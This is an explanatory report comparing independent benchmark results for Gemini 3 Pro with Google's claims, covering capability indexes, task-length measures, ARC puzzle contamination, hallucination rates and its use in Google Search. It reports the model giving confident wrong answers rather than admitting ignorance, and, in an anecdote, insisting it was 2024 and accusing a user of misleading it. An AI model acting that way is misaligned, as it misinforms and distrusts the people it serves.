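Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI, METR and ARC Prize, which don't sell the models they test, published results for Gemini 3 Pro. Their results mostly support Google's claim to first place on difficult questions with short answers, but the model's lead was small or absent on long tasks and office work.

### Artificial Analysis's index

Google gave Artificial Analysis access to Gemini 3 Pro before its release. The firm ran ten tests and combined the results into its Intelligence Index. Gemini 3 Pro scored 73, three points more than GPT-5.1, and Google led the index for the first time.

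Gemini 3 Pro came first in five of the ten tests. Three were exams: GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and MMLU-Pro, which covers general knowledge. The other two, LiveCodeBench and SciCode, consist of programming problems. The model scored 56% on SciCode, which uses problems from scientific research, beating the previous best by more than 10 points. It came second in both tests of agents, Terminal-Bench Hard and τ²-Bench Telecom, which simulates technical support at a telephone company.

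The choice of tests affected the ranking, as a revision in January 2026 made clear. Artificial Analysis dropped MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and the mathematics contest AIME 2025 because the best models had nearly mastered them. Gemini 3 Pro had led the first two. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* describes the three replacements:

- GDPval-AA asks for documents, spreadsheets and other files of the kind that office workers produce. GPT-5.2 led with a rating of 1,428, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 1,399 and the Chinese model GLM-4.7 with 1,185. Gemini 3 Pro was not among the leaders, even though Artificial Analysis used it as the judge.
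- CritPt contains 71 unpublished physics problems at doctoral level. GPT-5.2 solved 11.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 9.1%.
- AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge and penalises wrong answers. Gemini 3 Pro came first.

On the new index, GPT-5.2 scored 51, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 49 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 48. (The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* puts GPT-5.2 at 50.) AIgazine's *AI model index shows Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 leading* reports that those two models had tied at 73 on the old index and Opus 4.5 had scored 70. Opus 4.5 went from three points behind Gemini 3 Pro to one point ahead although neither model had changed, so gaps this small depend on what the tester counts.

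Gemini 3 Pro was cheaper to test than the two models above it. Artificial Analysis spent $988 running the new index on it, $1,510 on Opus 4.5 and $2,322 on GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting.

### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and collects results for others from the organisations that maintain them and from developers. It combines them all in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A plain average would be unfair because few models have taken every test, and a model that had taken only easy ones would look too good. Epoch AI instead estimates how difficult each benchmark is from the scores of models that have taken several. It assumes that a model with capability C will on average score

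1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

on a benchmark with difficulty D and slope a. A computer then finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the scores together. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 50% on it, one with 153 should score 65%, and one with 170 should score 98%. Near 100% the curve is almost flat, so an easy benchmark reveals little about the best models.

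Epoch AI set the index's arbitrary scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. When it launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the length of task a model could complete, as measured by METR.

Gemini 3 Pro ranked first of the 147 models that Epoch AI was tracking at the release. A later table from Epoch AI gives these scores, with 90% uncertainty ranges:

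| Model | Release date | ECI | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 | 148.9–152.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 149.6 | 148.6–150.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 150.0 | 148.0–152.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 153.3 | 151.7–155.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 154.6 | 152.5–157.1 |

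The 3.4-point lead over GPT-5.1 was real by this measure, since the two models' score ranges do not overlap. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the lead equaled about three months of progress.

GPT-5.2 nominally took first place 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro's release, but only by a quarter of a point. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the ranges imply a 56% chance that GPT-5.2 was the better model. For GPT-5.2 Pro, a more expensive version that uses more computation, the chance is about 88%. Epoch AI recalculates every score when new results arrive, and its *Gemini 3 Flash* now shows a wider gap, with 153 for Gemini 3 Pro and 157 for the strongest model OpenAI released on 11 December. This makes it more likely that OpenAI had retaken the lead by that date.

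Developers may report only flattering scores, which would skew the index, though Epoch AI's own tests reduce this effect. They can also train models to do well on popular benchmarks, which would raise a model's ECI without making the model more useful.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI also runs FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems that it keeps almost entirely private. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, so a computer can check the answer. When Epoch tested Gemini 3 Pro, FrontierMath had 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and 48 harder ones in Tier 4.

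According to AIgazine's *Gemini 3 Pro hits 38 on FrontierMath as Google takes lead*, Gemini 3 Pro solved 37.6% of the problems in Tiers 1–3, against 32.4% for GPT-5 and 31.0% for GPT-5.1. It solved 18.8% of Tier 4, against 12.5% for both OpenAI models. The Tier 4 lead is only three problems, nine against six, which is too small to mean much alone. Its lead of about 19 problems over GPT-5.1 in Tiers 1–3 is better evidence.

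Gemini 3 Pro led on FrontierMath, although any advantage from access to the problems would have gone to Google's rival OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark's development. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* explains that OpenAI has all 290 problems in Tiers 1–3, solutions to 237 of them, and 28 of the Tier 4 problems with their solutions. Google has no such access.

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.2 Pro, did much better, solving 15 of the 48 problems, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. It solved 10 of the 20 problems that OpenAI had never seen and only 5 of the 28 that OpenAI had seen, so there is no sign that access helped. Epoch AI entered the problems by hand on the ChatGPT website because of technical trouble with its usual software, which makes the comparison with other models slightly less exact. The standard GPT-5.2 scored 17%, solving one problem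 fewer than Gemini 3 Pro, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems*.

Epoch AI has since revised the problem set, and the best Tier 4 score on the new version is 100%.

### Why Epoch AI's scores differ from Google's

Epoch AI and Google both published results for Gemini 3 Pro on two of the same benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Model | Google's table | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
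| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3 Pro | 91.9% | 93% |
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.4% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2% | 73% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 71% |

Epoch AI's score on GPQA Diamond was higher than Google's for one model and lower for the other. These differences are probably due to chance. The test has 198 questions, so one percentage point is about two questions, and a model can easily gain or lose that many between runs.

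The SWE-bench gap is harder to explain this way. Three points on a test of 500 problems is about 16 problems, and both models scored lower when Epoch AI ran the test. The likely cause is the agent software, which a developer can choose to suit its own model.

In January 2026 METR published a test of how much the software matters, in which five models attempted the same tasks under its old software and its new one. The length of task that OpenAI's o3 could complete half the time fell from 94 minutes to 78, while the figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164. Only o3 and the older GPT-4o showed a statistically significant difference in their task scores, so the larger change for Claude may have been due to chance. Two scores on the same test can differ because of the software or by chance, and a single pair of scores is not enough to tell which.

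Epoch AI's results also reverse the order in Google's table on SWE-bench, the only benchmark Google conceded at launch. Claude Sonnet 4.5 led Gemini 3 Pro by one point in that table, which used the score Anthropic had reported, but trailed by two points when Epoch AI tested both models. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored 77% in Epoch AI's test, four points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro.

### METR and the length of tasks

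METR, a nonprofit research institute in Berkeley, California, studies whether AI could become dangerous by acting on its own. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model is predicted to complete in half of its attempts. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need, which is usually several times longer than the model takes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do many of them and records how long they take. An agent attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. The predicted chance of success on a task of length t is

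p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half. METR also reports the length at which the chance is 80%.

METR added Gemini 3 Pro on 3 February 2026, eleven weeks after the release. These are the first results for it and its two main rivals on the same version of the test:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
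|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 h 57 min | 43 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 42 min |
| GPT-5.2 (high reasoning) | 6 h 34 min | 55 min |

Gemini 3 Pro's time horizon was well behind Opus 4.5's at 50% success but level with it at 80%. Putting both figures into the formula gives β ≈ 0.81 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.68 for Opus 4.5. The predicted success rates are then 75% for Gemini 3 Pro and 76% for Opus 4.5 on a one-hour task, and 36% and 43% on an eight-hour task. Opus 4.5's advantage appears only on long tasks, where METR has the least data.

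In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had made the curves too shallow and inflated the 50% horizons of strong models. Gemini 3 Pro's horizon fell to 3 hours 44 minutes, the figure that Epoch AI now lists. GPT-5.2's fell to about 5.9 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, so it still ranked above Gemini 3 Pro.

These estimates are very uncertain. Before the correction, METR's range for Opus 4.5 ran from 2 hours 50 minutes to over 12 hours, which easily includes Gemini 3 Pro's result. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that ranges this wide cannot distinguish even models with obvious differences in ability. The ranges somewhat overstate the uncertainty when comparing models, because they account for the chance that METR could have picked entirely different tasks. All three models attempted the same tasks,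 so a hard selection would have lowered all their results.

The main weakness is a shortage of long tasks, which more computing time would not fix. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the length of the rest. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. It also found that other reasonable ways of fitting the curve would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

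METR's result also showed a limit of the ECI. In December Epoch AI had used the index to predict time horizons, and AIgazine's *Epoch data shows Gemini 3 Pro leads with 4.9-hour time horizon* reported predictions of 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 for Opus 4.5. METR found that Gemini 3 Pro had the shortest horizon of the three. The index had predicted the horizons of earlier models well, with an R² of 0.92, but those models ranged from very weak to very strong. An index that is accurate over such a wide range can still put three similar models in the wrong order. It probably did so here because Gemini 3 Pro was better at exams than at long tasks.

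### Tests closer to paid work

Two other benchmarks in Epoch AI's records show the same pattern. GDPval, which OpenAI created, covers 44 occupations in nine industries. Models produce finished work, such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet, and experts compare it with a human professional's version. Gemini 3 Pro scored 40%, up from Gemini 2.5 Pro's 23% but behind Claude Sonnet 4.5's 43%. The Claude model was seven weeks older than Gemini 3 Pro and scored 5 points lower on the ECI.

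The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on projects that freelancers completed for clients, in fields such as design, architecture and video production. An agent succeeds if a reasonable client would accept its work. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 1% of projects, the same as its predecessor, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 2%. These rates are so low that the order means little. Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% on Humanity's Last Exam, up from its predecessor's 22%, but showed no visible gain in its ability to complete freelance jobs.

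Differences between professional projects and exam questions could explain this. The projects often involve several kinds of files, their instructions leave much unsaid, and one serious defect can make the whole product unusable.

### ARC Prize's verification

ARC-AGI-2, the set of coloured-grid puzzles on which Gemini 3 Pro nearly doubled GPT-5.1's score, has more protection against memorisation than most benchmarks. Each puzzle follows a different rule and was solved by at least two ordinary people (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). A test-taker gets two attempts at each answer. ARC Prize tests commercial models itself on 120 unpublished puzzles. It calls these "semi-private" because testing a commercial model means sending the puzzles to the company's servers.

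ARC Prize also records what each system costs to run, so readers can see whether a higher score came from a better model or a larger budget. The last column below shows the cost per attempted puzzle divided by the share solved.

| System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle | Cost per solved puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 17.6% | $1.17 | $6.65 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.1% | $0.81 | $2.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 | $5.85 |
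| GPT-5.2 | 52.9% | $1.90 | $3.59 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | 54% | $31 | $57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | $0.96 | $1.25 |

The figures for GPT-5.1 come from The Algorithmic Bridge's *Google Gemini 3 Is the Best Model Ever*, those for Opus 4.5 from ARC Prize (2025), those for GPT-5.2 from *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, and those for Gemini 3.1 Pro from *Gemini Takes the Lead*.

Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-5.1 at a lower cost, so its lead did not come simply from using more computation. Opus 4.5 overtook Gemini six days later but cost more than twice as much per solved puzzle. GPT-5.2 also cost more than Gemini, though its much higher score may be worth the price to someone who needs the answer.

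The company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% without changing the model, but at 38 times the cost. Its software has the model propose a solution, checks it against the puzzle's examples, and repeatedly sends it back for improvement. Google's Deep Think, which also uses more computation on each question, was expensive too. On one puzzle from the older and easier ARC-AGI-1, Gemini 3 Pro wrote 96 tokens of reasoning and Deep Think wrote 138,000. ARC Prize provisionally estimated that Deep Think cost about $44 per puzzle on that benchmark, assuming Gemini 3 Pro's rates because Google had not yet set a price.

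### Had Gemini 3 seen puzzles like these before?

Keeping the test puzzles private stops a model from memorising their answers, but Chollet and colleagues argue that this is no longer enough. A reasoning model can adapt what it knows to new problems of a familiar kind. ARC Prize has published hundreds of training puzzles in the test's format, and people have written a great deal about them online. A model that has learned from enough of this material may do well on the private puzzles without being equally good at unfamiliar problems. The researchers call this overfitting on knowledge and believe it is happening with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

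ARC Prize sends a model each grid as rows of digits and does not mention ARC or colours. While working on a puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think nevertheless wrote "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." In the pictures that ARC Prize shows to people, 3 is green and 6 is magenta. The model could hardly have matched these colours by chance, so it must have recognised the format and drawn the colours from its training data. The same presumably applies to the standard Gemini 3 Pro, because Deep Think is a setting of that model.

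Chollet and colleagues write that they cannot tell whether the overfitting is accidental or intentional, and cannot measure how much it raises scores. Gemini's knowledge of the colours shows that its training data included ARC material, which is almost unavoidable for a model trained on a large part of the web. Knowing the colours does not by itself help anyone find the rule in a puzzle. It is also unclear from the quotation whether Gemini was trained on more of this material than its rivals. If GPT-5.1 was trained on the same pages, the comparison would still be fair, although both scores would exaggerate how well the models handle something new.

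I would expect such exposure to explain part of the score and not the whole lead.

ARC Prize responded with a different kind of test, ARC-AGI-3. It is a set of small games without instructions, in which the player has to explore to discover the goal.

### How long the lead lasted

The answer ranges from a day to a little over three weeks, counting from the release of Gemini 3 Pro to the release of the first model that matched or beat it:

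| Measure | First model to match or pass Gemini 3 Pro | Days |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (tied) | 1 |
| ARC-AGI-2, standard models | Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | GPT-5.2 | 23 |
| Artificial Analysis's old index | GPT-5.2 (tied) | 23 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 23 |

Testers often need weeks to evaluate a model, so nobody could have read these dates off a leaderboard at the time. METR published a result for Opus 4.5 before it added Gemini 3 Pro, so Google's model never ranked first on METR's public chart.

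Google regained first place on Artificial Analysis's index in February 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57 on the revised version, four points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 and six ahead of GPT-5.2, and came first in six of the ten tests, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. It used about as many tokens as Gemini 3 Pro, so the improvement did not come from longer reasoning. Like Gemini 3 Pro, it was relatively weak on long tasks, with a time horizon of about 6.4 hours, against 12 for Opus 4.6. Epoch AI placed it slightly below Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex.

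Gemini 3 Pro now ranks 55th on the ECI, 20 points below the best model. Artificial Analysis has changed its index again since January, and in June 2026 it gave half the weight to tests of agents. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3 Pro Preview (High)* lists an estimated score of 28, just above the median of 26 for comparable models. This score is on a new scale and cannot be compared with the earlier 73 or 48.

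How far other models have moved ahead depends on the kind of task. Epoch AI's records from November 2026 compare Gemini 3 Pro with the best result on each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Gemini 3 Pro | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 93% | 97% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 73% | 83% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 38% | 55% |
| GDPval | 40% | 50% |
| METR time horizon | 3 h 44 min | 17 h 25 min |
| Remote Labor Index | 1% | 41% |

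Scores on graduate-level science questions had little room left to improve. The largest change has been in freelance projects, where Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 1% of the time and the best system now succeeds about 40% of the time.

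## Factual knowledge and the tendency to guess

In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro recalled more facts than any other model Artificial Analysis had tested. When it could not recall a fact, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Both findings come from AA-Omniscience, a test that Artificial Analysis published two days before Google released the model.

### How AA-Omniscience works

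*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from tax and medicine to programming libraries. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the researchers aimed to make them hard enough that only an expert would know the answers. The model being tested cannot search or consult documents. It is told to give only the answer, and that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong.

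Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then gives each answer one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it is not certain, the grade is "not attempted". With c, p, i and a as the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, the three measures are:

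- Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate excludes questions the model answered correctly, so a model that got 99 out of 100 questions right and guessed wrong on the last would have a rate of 100%. The index runs from −100 to 100, and a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds.

### What Gemini 3 Pro's scores imply

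Gemini 3 Pro had an index of 13 and a hallucination rate of 88%. If c now stands for the share of questions it got right, the share it got wrong is 0.88 × (1 − c), so

c − 0.88 × (1 − c) = 0.13

c = 1.01 / 1.88 ≈ 0.54

The model answered about 54% of the 6,000 questions correctly and 41% incorrectly. It declined or only partially answered the remaining 5% or so. It therefore gave over 2,400 wrong answers, despite the instruction to admit when it didn't know.

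The accuracy figures published around that time agree with this. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gives 53%, and *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* gives 54%. The index and the rate are both rounded, so the exact accuracy could be between 53.3% and 54.1%, which is consistent with both published figures. By April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listed 56%, which would imply an index of about 17 if the rate was still 88%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy also rose, from 53% in February to 55% in March. A change in the questions or the grading would explain both increases.

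The table compares Gemini 3 Pro with other models of the time. The third and fourth columns of figures can be calculated from the first two, as can the indexes for GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Right answers, share of right and wrong | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 88% | 41% | 57% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | 58% | 33% | 57% | 10 |
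| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 48% | 31% | 54% | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 26% | 22% | 42% | −6 |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 81% | 49% | 44% | −10 |

A model can have a high hallucination rate even if most of its answers are correct. When Gemini 3 Pro gave an answer, it was right about as often as Opus 4.5 and more often than Haiku 4.5, which had by far the lowest hallucination rate of the six models. Haiku declined most questions but still gave more wrong answers than right ones. These questions are also much harder than most of what people ask a chatbot, so all six models should give a smaller share of false answers in ordinary use.

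Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The index penalizes a wrong answer as much as it rewards a right one. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could halve the penalty, which would increase Gemini 3 Pro's lead over Opus 4.5 from 3 points to about 7. But if a wrong answer does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a right one does good, Opus 4.5 is the better choice, so a lawyer who cannot check every answer might well prefer it.

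### Why Google's scores did not show the guessing

Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1%, about twice GPT-5.1's score, on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions. This accuracy figure doesn't show how many of the remaining questions the model declined to answer and how many it answered incorrectly.

When a test doesn't penalize wrong answers, guessing can only help. A model with a 20% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining. On AA-Omniscience, which deducts a point for a wrong answer, the same guess loses 0.6 points on average (0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6), so a model should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. Jackson and colleagues argue that tests without a penalty have encouraged developers to train models that guess. This may have happened with Gemini 3 Pro, but its scores alone cannot show why it guessed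 so often.

SimpleQA Verified does have a mild penalty in its main score. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, the Google researchers who selected its 1,000 questions from an OpenAI test, use the F1 score. This is the harmonic mean of two shares, the right answers among all questions and the right answers among those attempted. It works out as

F1 = 2 × right answers / (all questions + attempted questions)

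A guess raises this score if its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. A model with an F1 of 72% should therefore guess whenever its chance of being right is above 36%, well below the 50% that AA-Omniscience requires.

Haas and colleagues' results for two older models show that F1 scores can differ widely even when the models' answers are about equally accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 of 55.6 and Claude Opus 4 had 28.3, but when they answered, Gemini was right 55.9% of the time and Claude 54.1%. Claude declined 64.5% of the questions and Gemini only 1.1%. Gemini got more questions right, and may have known more, but it also gave wrong answers to about 44% of all the questions, against 16% for Claude.

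Google's own research found the same tendency in Gemini 3 Pro. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 2,104 questions that reflect common user interests and can be answered from Wikipedia. Without search, Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4% correctly and declined only 1.4%. If the remaining answers are counted as wrong, its hallucination rate by Artificial Analysis's formula is about 94%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 31.3% of the questions but answered only 28.9% correctly. *The FACTS Leaderboard* notes that guessing is the best strategy when models are scored only on accuracy.

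Gemini 3 Pro's overall gain over Gemini 2.5 Pro on FACTS came entirely from two of the benchmark's four parts, questions answered from memory and questions answered with a search tool. The two models were level on questions about images. On the part that tests whether answers stick to a document the user supplies, the score fell from 74.2% to 69.0%, more than the margins of error would explain. The image questions also show a trade-off like the one in AA-Omniscience. Gemini 3 Pro's answers included the essential facts more often than GPT-5's (68.4% against 59.9%), but were also more likely to contradict the image or known facts.

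Search reduces the problem considerably. Haas and colleagues report near-perfect results on SimpleQA Verified when models can use tools. On the FACTS search questions, which often require several steps, Gemini 3 Pro answered 83.8% correctly, the best result of the 15 models, and about 12% incorrectly. Errors also remain in Google's own products. The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) reports a study of 4,326 Google searches in which answers generated with Gemini 3 were accurate 91% of the time.

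### The model that would not accept the year 2025

The best-known story about Gemini 3's overconfidence comes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who got access a day before its release. According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, the model insisted that it was still 2024 and suggested that he was trying to mislead it. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* explains that the model had no internet connection at first. Once it could look up the date, it apologised. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* quotes its reply, "I am suffering from a massive case of temporal shock right now."

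Other users had the same problem. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on LessWrong, a newsletter writer describes asking Gemini 3 Pro to edit nonfiction about recent events in AI. The summary of the model's reasoning included the line "It seems I must treat this as a purely fictional scenario". The problem predates Gemini 3. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports that the earlier model assumed a 2025 date was an error in the computer's clock.

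These anecdotes don't show how often the problem occurred. Gemini could not have determined the date from its training data, but its mistake was to favor its own estimate over what the user told it. This resembles guessing at an obscure fact, because in both cases the model fails to account for gaps in its knowledge.

### Later Gemini models guessed much less

Gemini 3 Flash, released in December, still tended to guess, with a hallucination rate of 91% according to TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart*. The large improvement came in February with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) reports that the rate fell 38 points, from 88% to 50%, and that the index rose by 17.

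Accuracy hardly changed, at 53%. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore answered about 23% of the questions wrong, down from 41%, and declined or partially answered about the same share. If the two models had roughly the same factual knowledge, nearly all the guesses that the newer one avoided would have been wrong. Guessing had added very little to Gemini 3 Pro's score, and Google could reduce it without reducing the model's wide knowledge.

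The improvement may not carry over to other kinds of work, such as fact-checking, which is a different task from knowing when to decline a question. In an internal test by The Decoder, Gemini 3.1 Pro verified only about a quarter of the statements, fewer than Gemini 3 Pro and far fewer than Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2. The outlet described these as initial tests and gave few details.

By late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed hallucination rates of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest of any model. This version of the test has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy, so its results are not strictly comparable with earlier ones. The change should affect the hallucination rate less than accuracy, because the rate excludes questions that a model gets right.

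Carbon also had the highest index, 54. The same arithmetic as before gives about 59% right, 5% wrong and 37% declined or partially answered. Argon guessed even less, with a rate of 4%, but its index was outside the top three, the lowest of which was 46, so it must have been right on less than half the questions. A model can reach a rate of zero by declining everything, so a low rate is only useful alongside high accuracy. Artificial Analysis now counts the two separately in its overall index and gives accuracy twice the weight, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A model that declined every question would still get a third of the marks for this test.

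### Does high recall mean a large model?

On launch day, Artificial Analysis wrote that Gemini 3 Pro's lead in accuracy "may point to it being a much larger model than its competitors". Jackson and colleagues found a clear association between model size and accuracy, but only among models with freely downloadable weights, because most other developers keep their models' sizes secret.

Grok 4 is a partial exception. *AA-Omniscience* (Artificial Analysis, 2025) notes that Elon Musk has said Grok 4 has 3 trillion parameters. Its accuracy of 39% was the highest before Gemini 3 Pro. Extending the trend to Gemini 3 Pro's 54% would suggest that model is larger still. But this assumes that Google and xAI get the same amount of knowledge from each parameter, although they use different data and training methods.

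In March 2026 Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 3 Flash an accuracy of 54%, only two points below Gemini 3 Pro, although Google sells Flash as the faster and cheaper model. If Flash is much smaller than Pro, size cannot be the main reason for Google's lead. However, Google built Flash on Pro, so Flash may have got some of its knowledge from the larger model, which may still have needed its size to learn the facts. Gemini 3 Pro is probably a large model, given its accuracy, but this evidence is too indirect to show that it was larger than its rivals, or by how much.

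## Gemini 3 in Google Search from the first day

Gemini 3 Pro answered factual questions better when it could search the web, and Google connected the model to Google Search on launch day. At first, only American subscribers could use it there, and only in AI Mode.

### From a question to an answer

At first, users chose which model answered. Reid promised that within weeks Google's software would send subscribers' hardest questions to Gemini 3 Pro and simpler ones to faster models. Google turned on this routing in AI Mode on 26 November, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Gemini 3 Now Powering Google AI Mode For Some Queries, Automatically* (2025). Routing saves time and computation, but if the software misclassifies a hard question as easy, the user gets a weaker answer and may not notice.

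AI Mode then splits the question into several searches, a technique Google calls query fan-out. A question about which of two towns would suit a family with a dog might lead to separate searches for rents, schools and parks. Reid wrote that Gemini 3 let Search run more of these searches and find pages it would previously have missed, but gave no figures for either.

Finally, the model writes an answer from the pages it has found and links to them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This makes it rely less on its memory, which matters because Gemini 3 Pro often guessed. It can still misread a page or add a claim that no page supports.

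AI Overviews work in a similar way, except that Google first decides whether to show one. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) explain in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* that a custom Gemini model works with Google's ranking system and its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things. Google says it shows an Overview when it expects one to add something to the ordinary results, and holds back on sensitive or fast-changing subjects. It does not publish the exact criteria.

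Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches from a computer in the United States in March and April 2026. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of the searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of the others. Nearly 30% of the websites cited in the Overviews did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same search. Fan-out may explain this, since the extra searches bring up other pages.

### Pages written for a single question

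Gemini 3 also brought generative interfaces to AI Mode. Besides text, the model can write a layout, an interactive tool or a simulation for a single question. In one of Reid's examples, a user is researching mortgages and the model determines that a calculator would help. It codes one and puts it in the answer so the user can compare two loans.

Such a calculator needs the standard formula for a monthly payment,

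M = P · r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

where P is the sum borrowed, r the monthly interest rate and n the number of payments. Suppose the user compares $400,000 over 30 years at 6% with the same sum over 15 years at 5.5%. The payments are $2,398 and $3,268 a month, and the total interest is about $463,000 and $188,000. The user can then change the rate and see new results without asking the model again. But a calculator with a mistake in its formula would look just as convincing.

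Google's researchers tested the method in their own system, which *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026) describes. A model writes a complete web page with the help of search and image generation, and small programs then repair common errors. The model also gets long instructions, which were about 3,000 words long in an early prototype. The prototype's instructions banned "walls of text" and required an interactive application even for simple questions, such as a working clock for "what's the time?"

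The researchers took 100 random prompts from LMArena, removed eight, and wrote another 100 that asked for information. For each prompt, two human raters compared the generated page with each alternative and could declare a tie. The alternatives included an ordinary chatbot answer with headings and lists, the top Google result, and a website a freelance developer had made for that prompt. The freelancers earned $100 to $130 per site, spent three to five hours on each, and could use AI tools.

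| Alternative | LMArena prompts: preferred generated page / alternative | Google's prompts: preferred generated page / alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancer's website | 35.3% / 50.0% | 30.0% / 55.5% |
| Formatted chatbot answer | 82.8% / 13.9% | 90.5% / 6.5% |
| Top Google result | 90.0% / 6.7% | 73.5% / 19.0% |
| Plain text | 97.0% / 3.0% | 95.5% / 3.5% |

Leviathan and colleagues say that their pages were at least comparable to the freelancers' in half of the cases. That figure includes ties, and the raters preferred the freelancers' work overall. The lead over chatbot answers is far too large to be chance. However, the raters saw finished pages, while real users often wait a minute or two for one, or about half that if the page appears piece by piece. Many of Google's own prompts also suited a visual answer, such as "Cute monster gallery" and "maze generator and solver". The raters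 gave their preferences and did not check facts.

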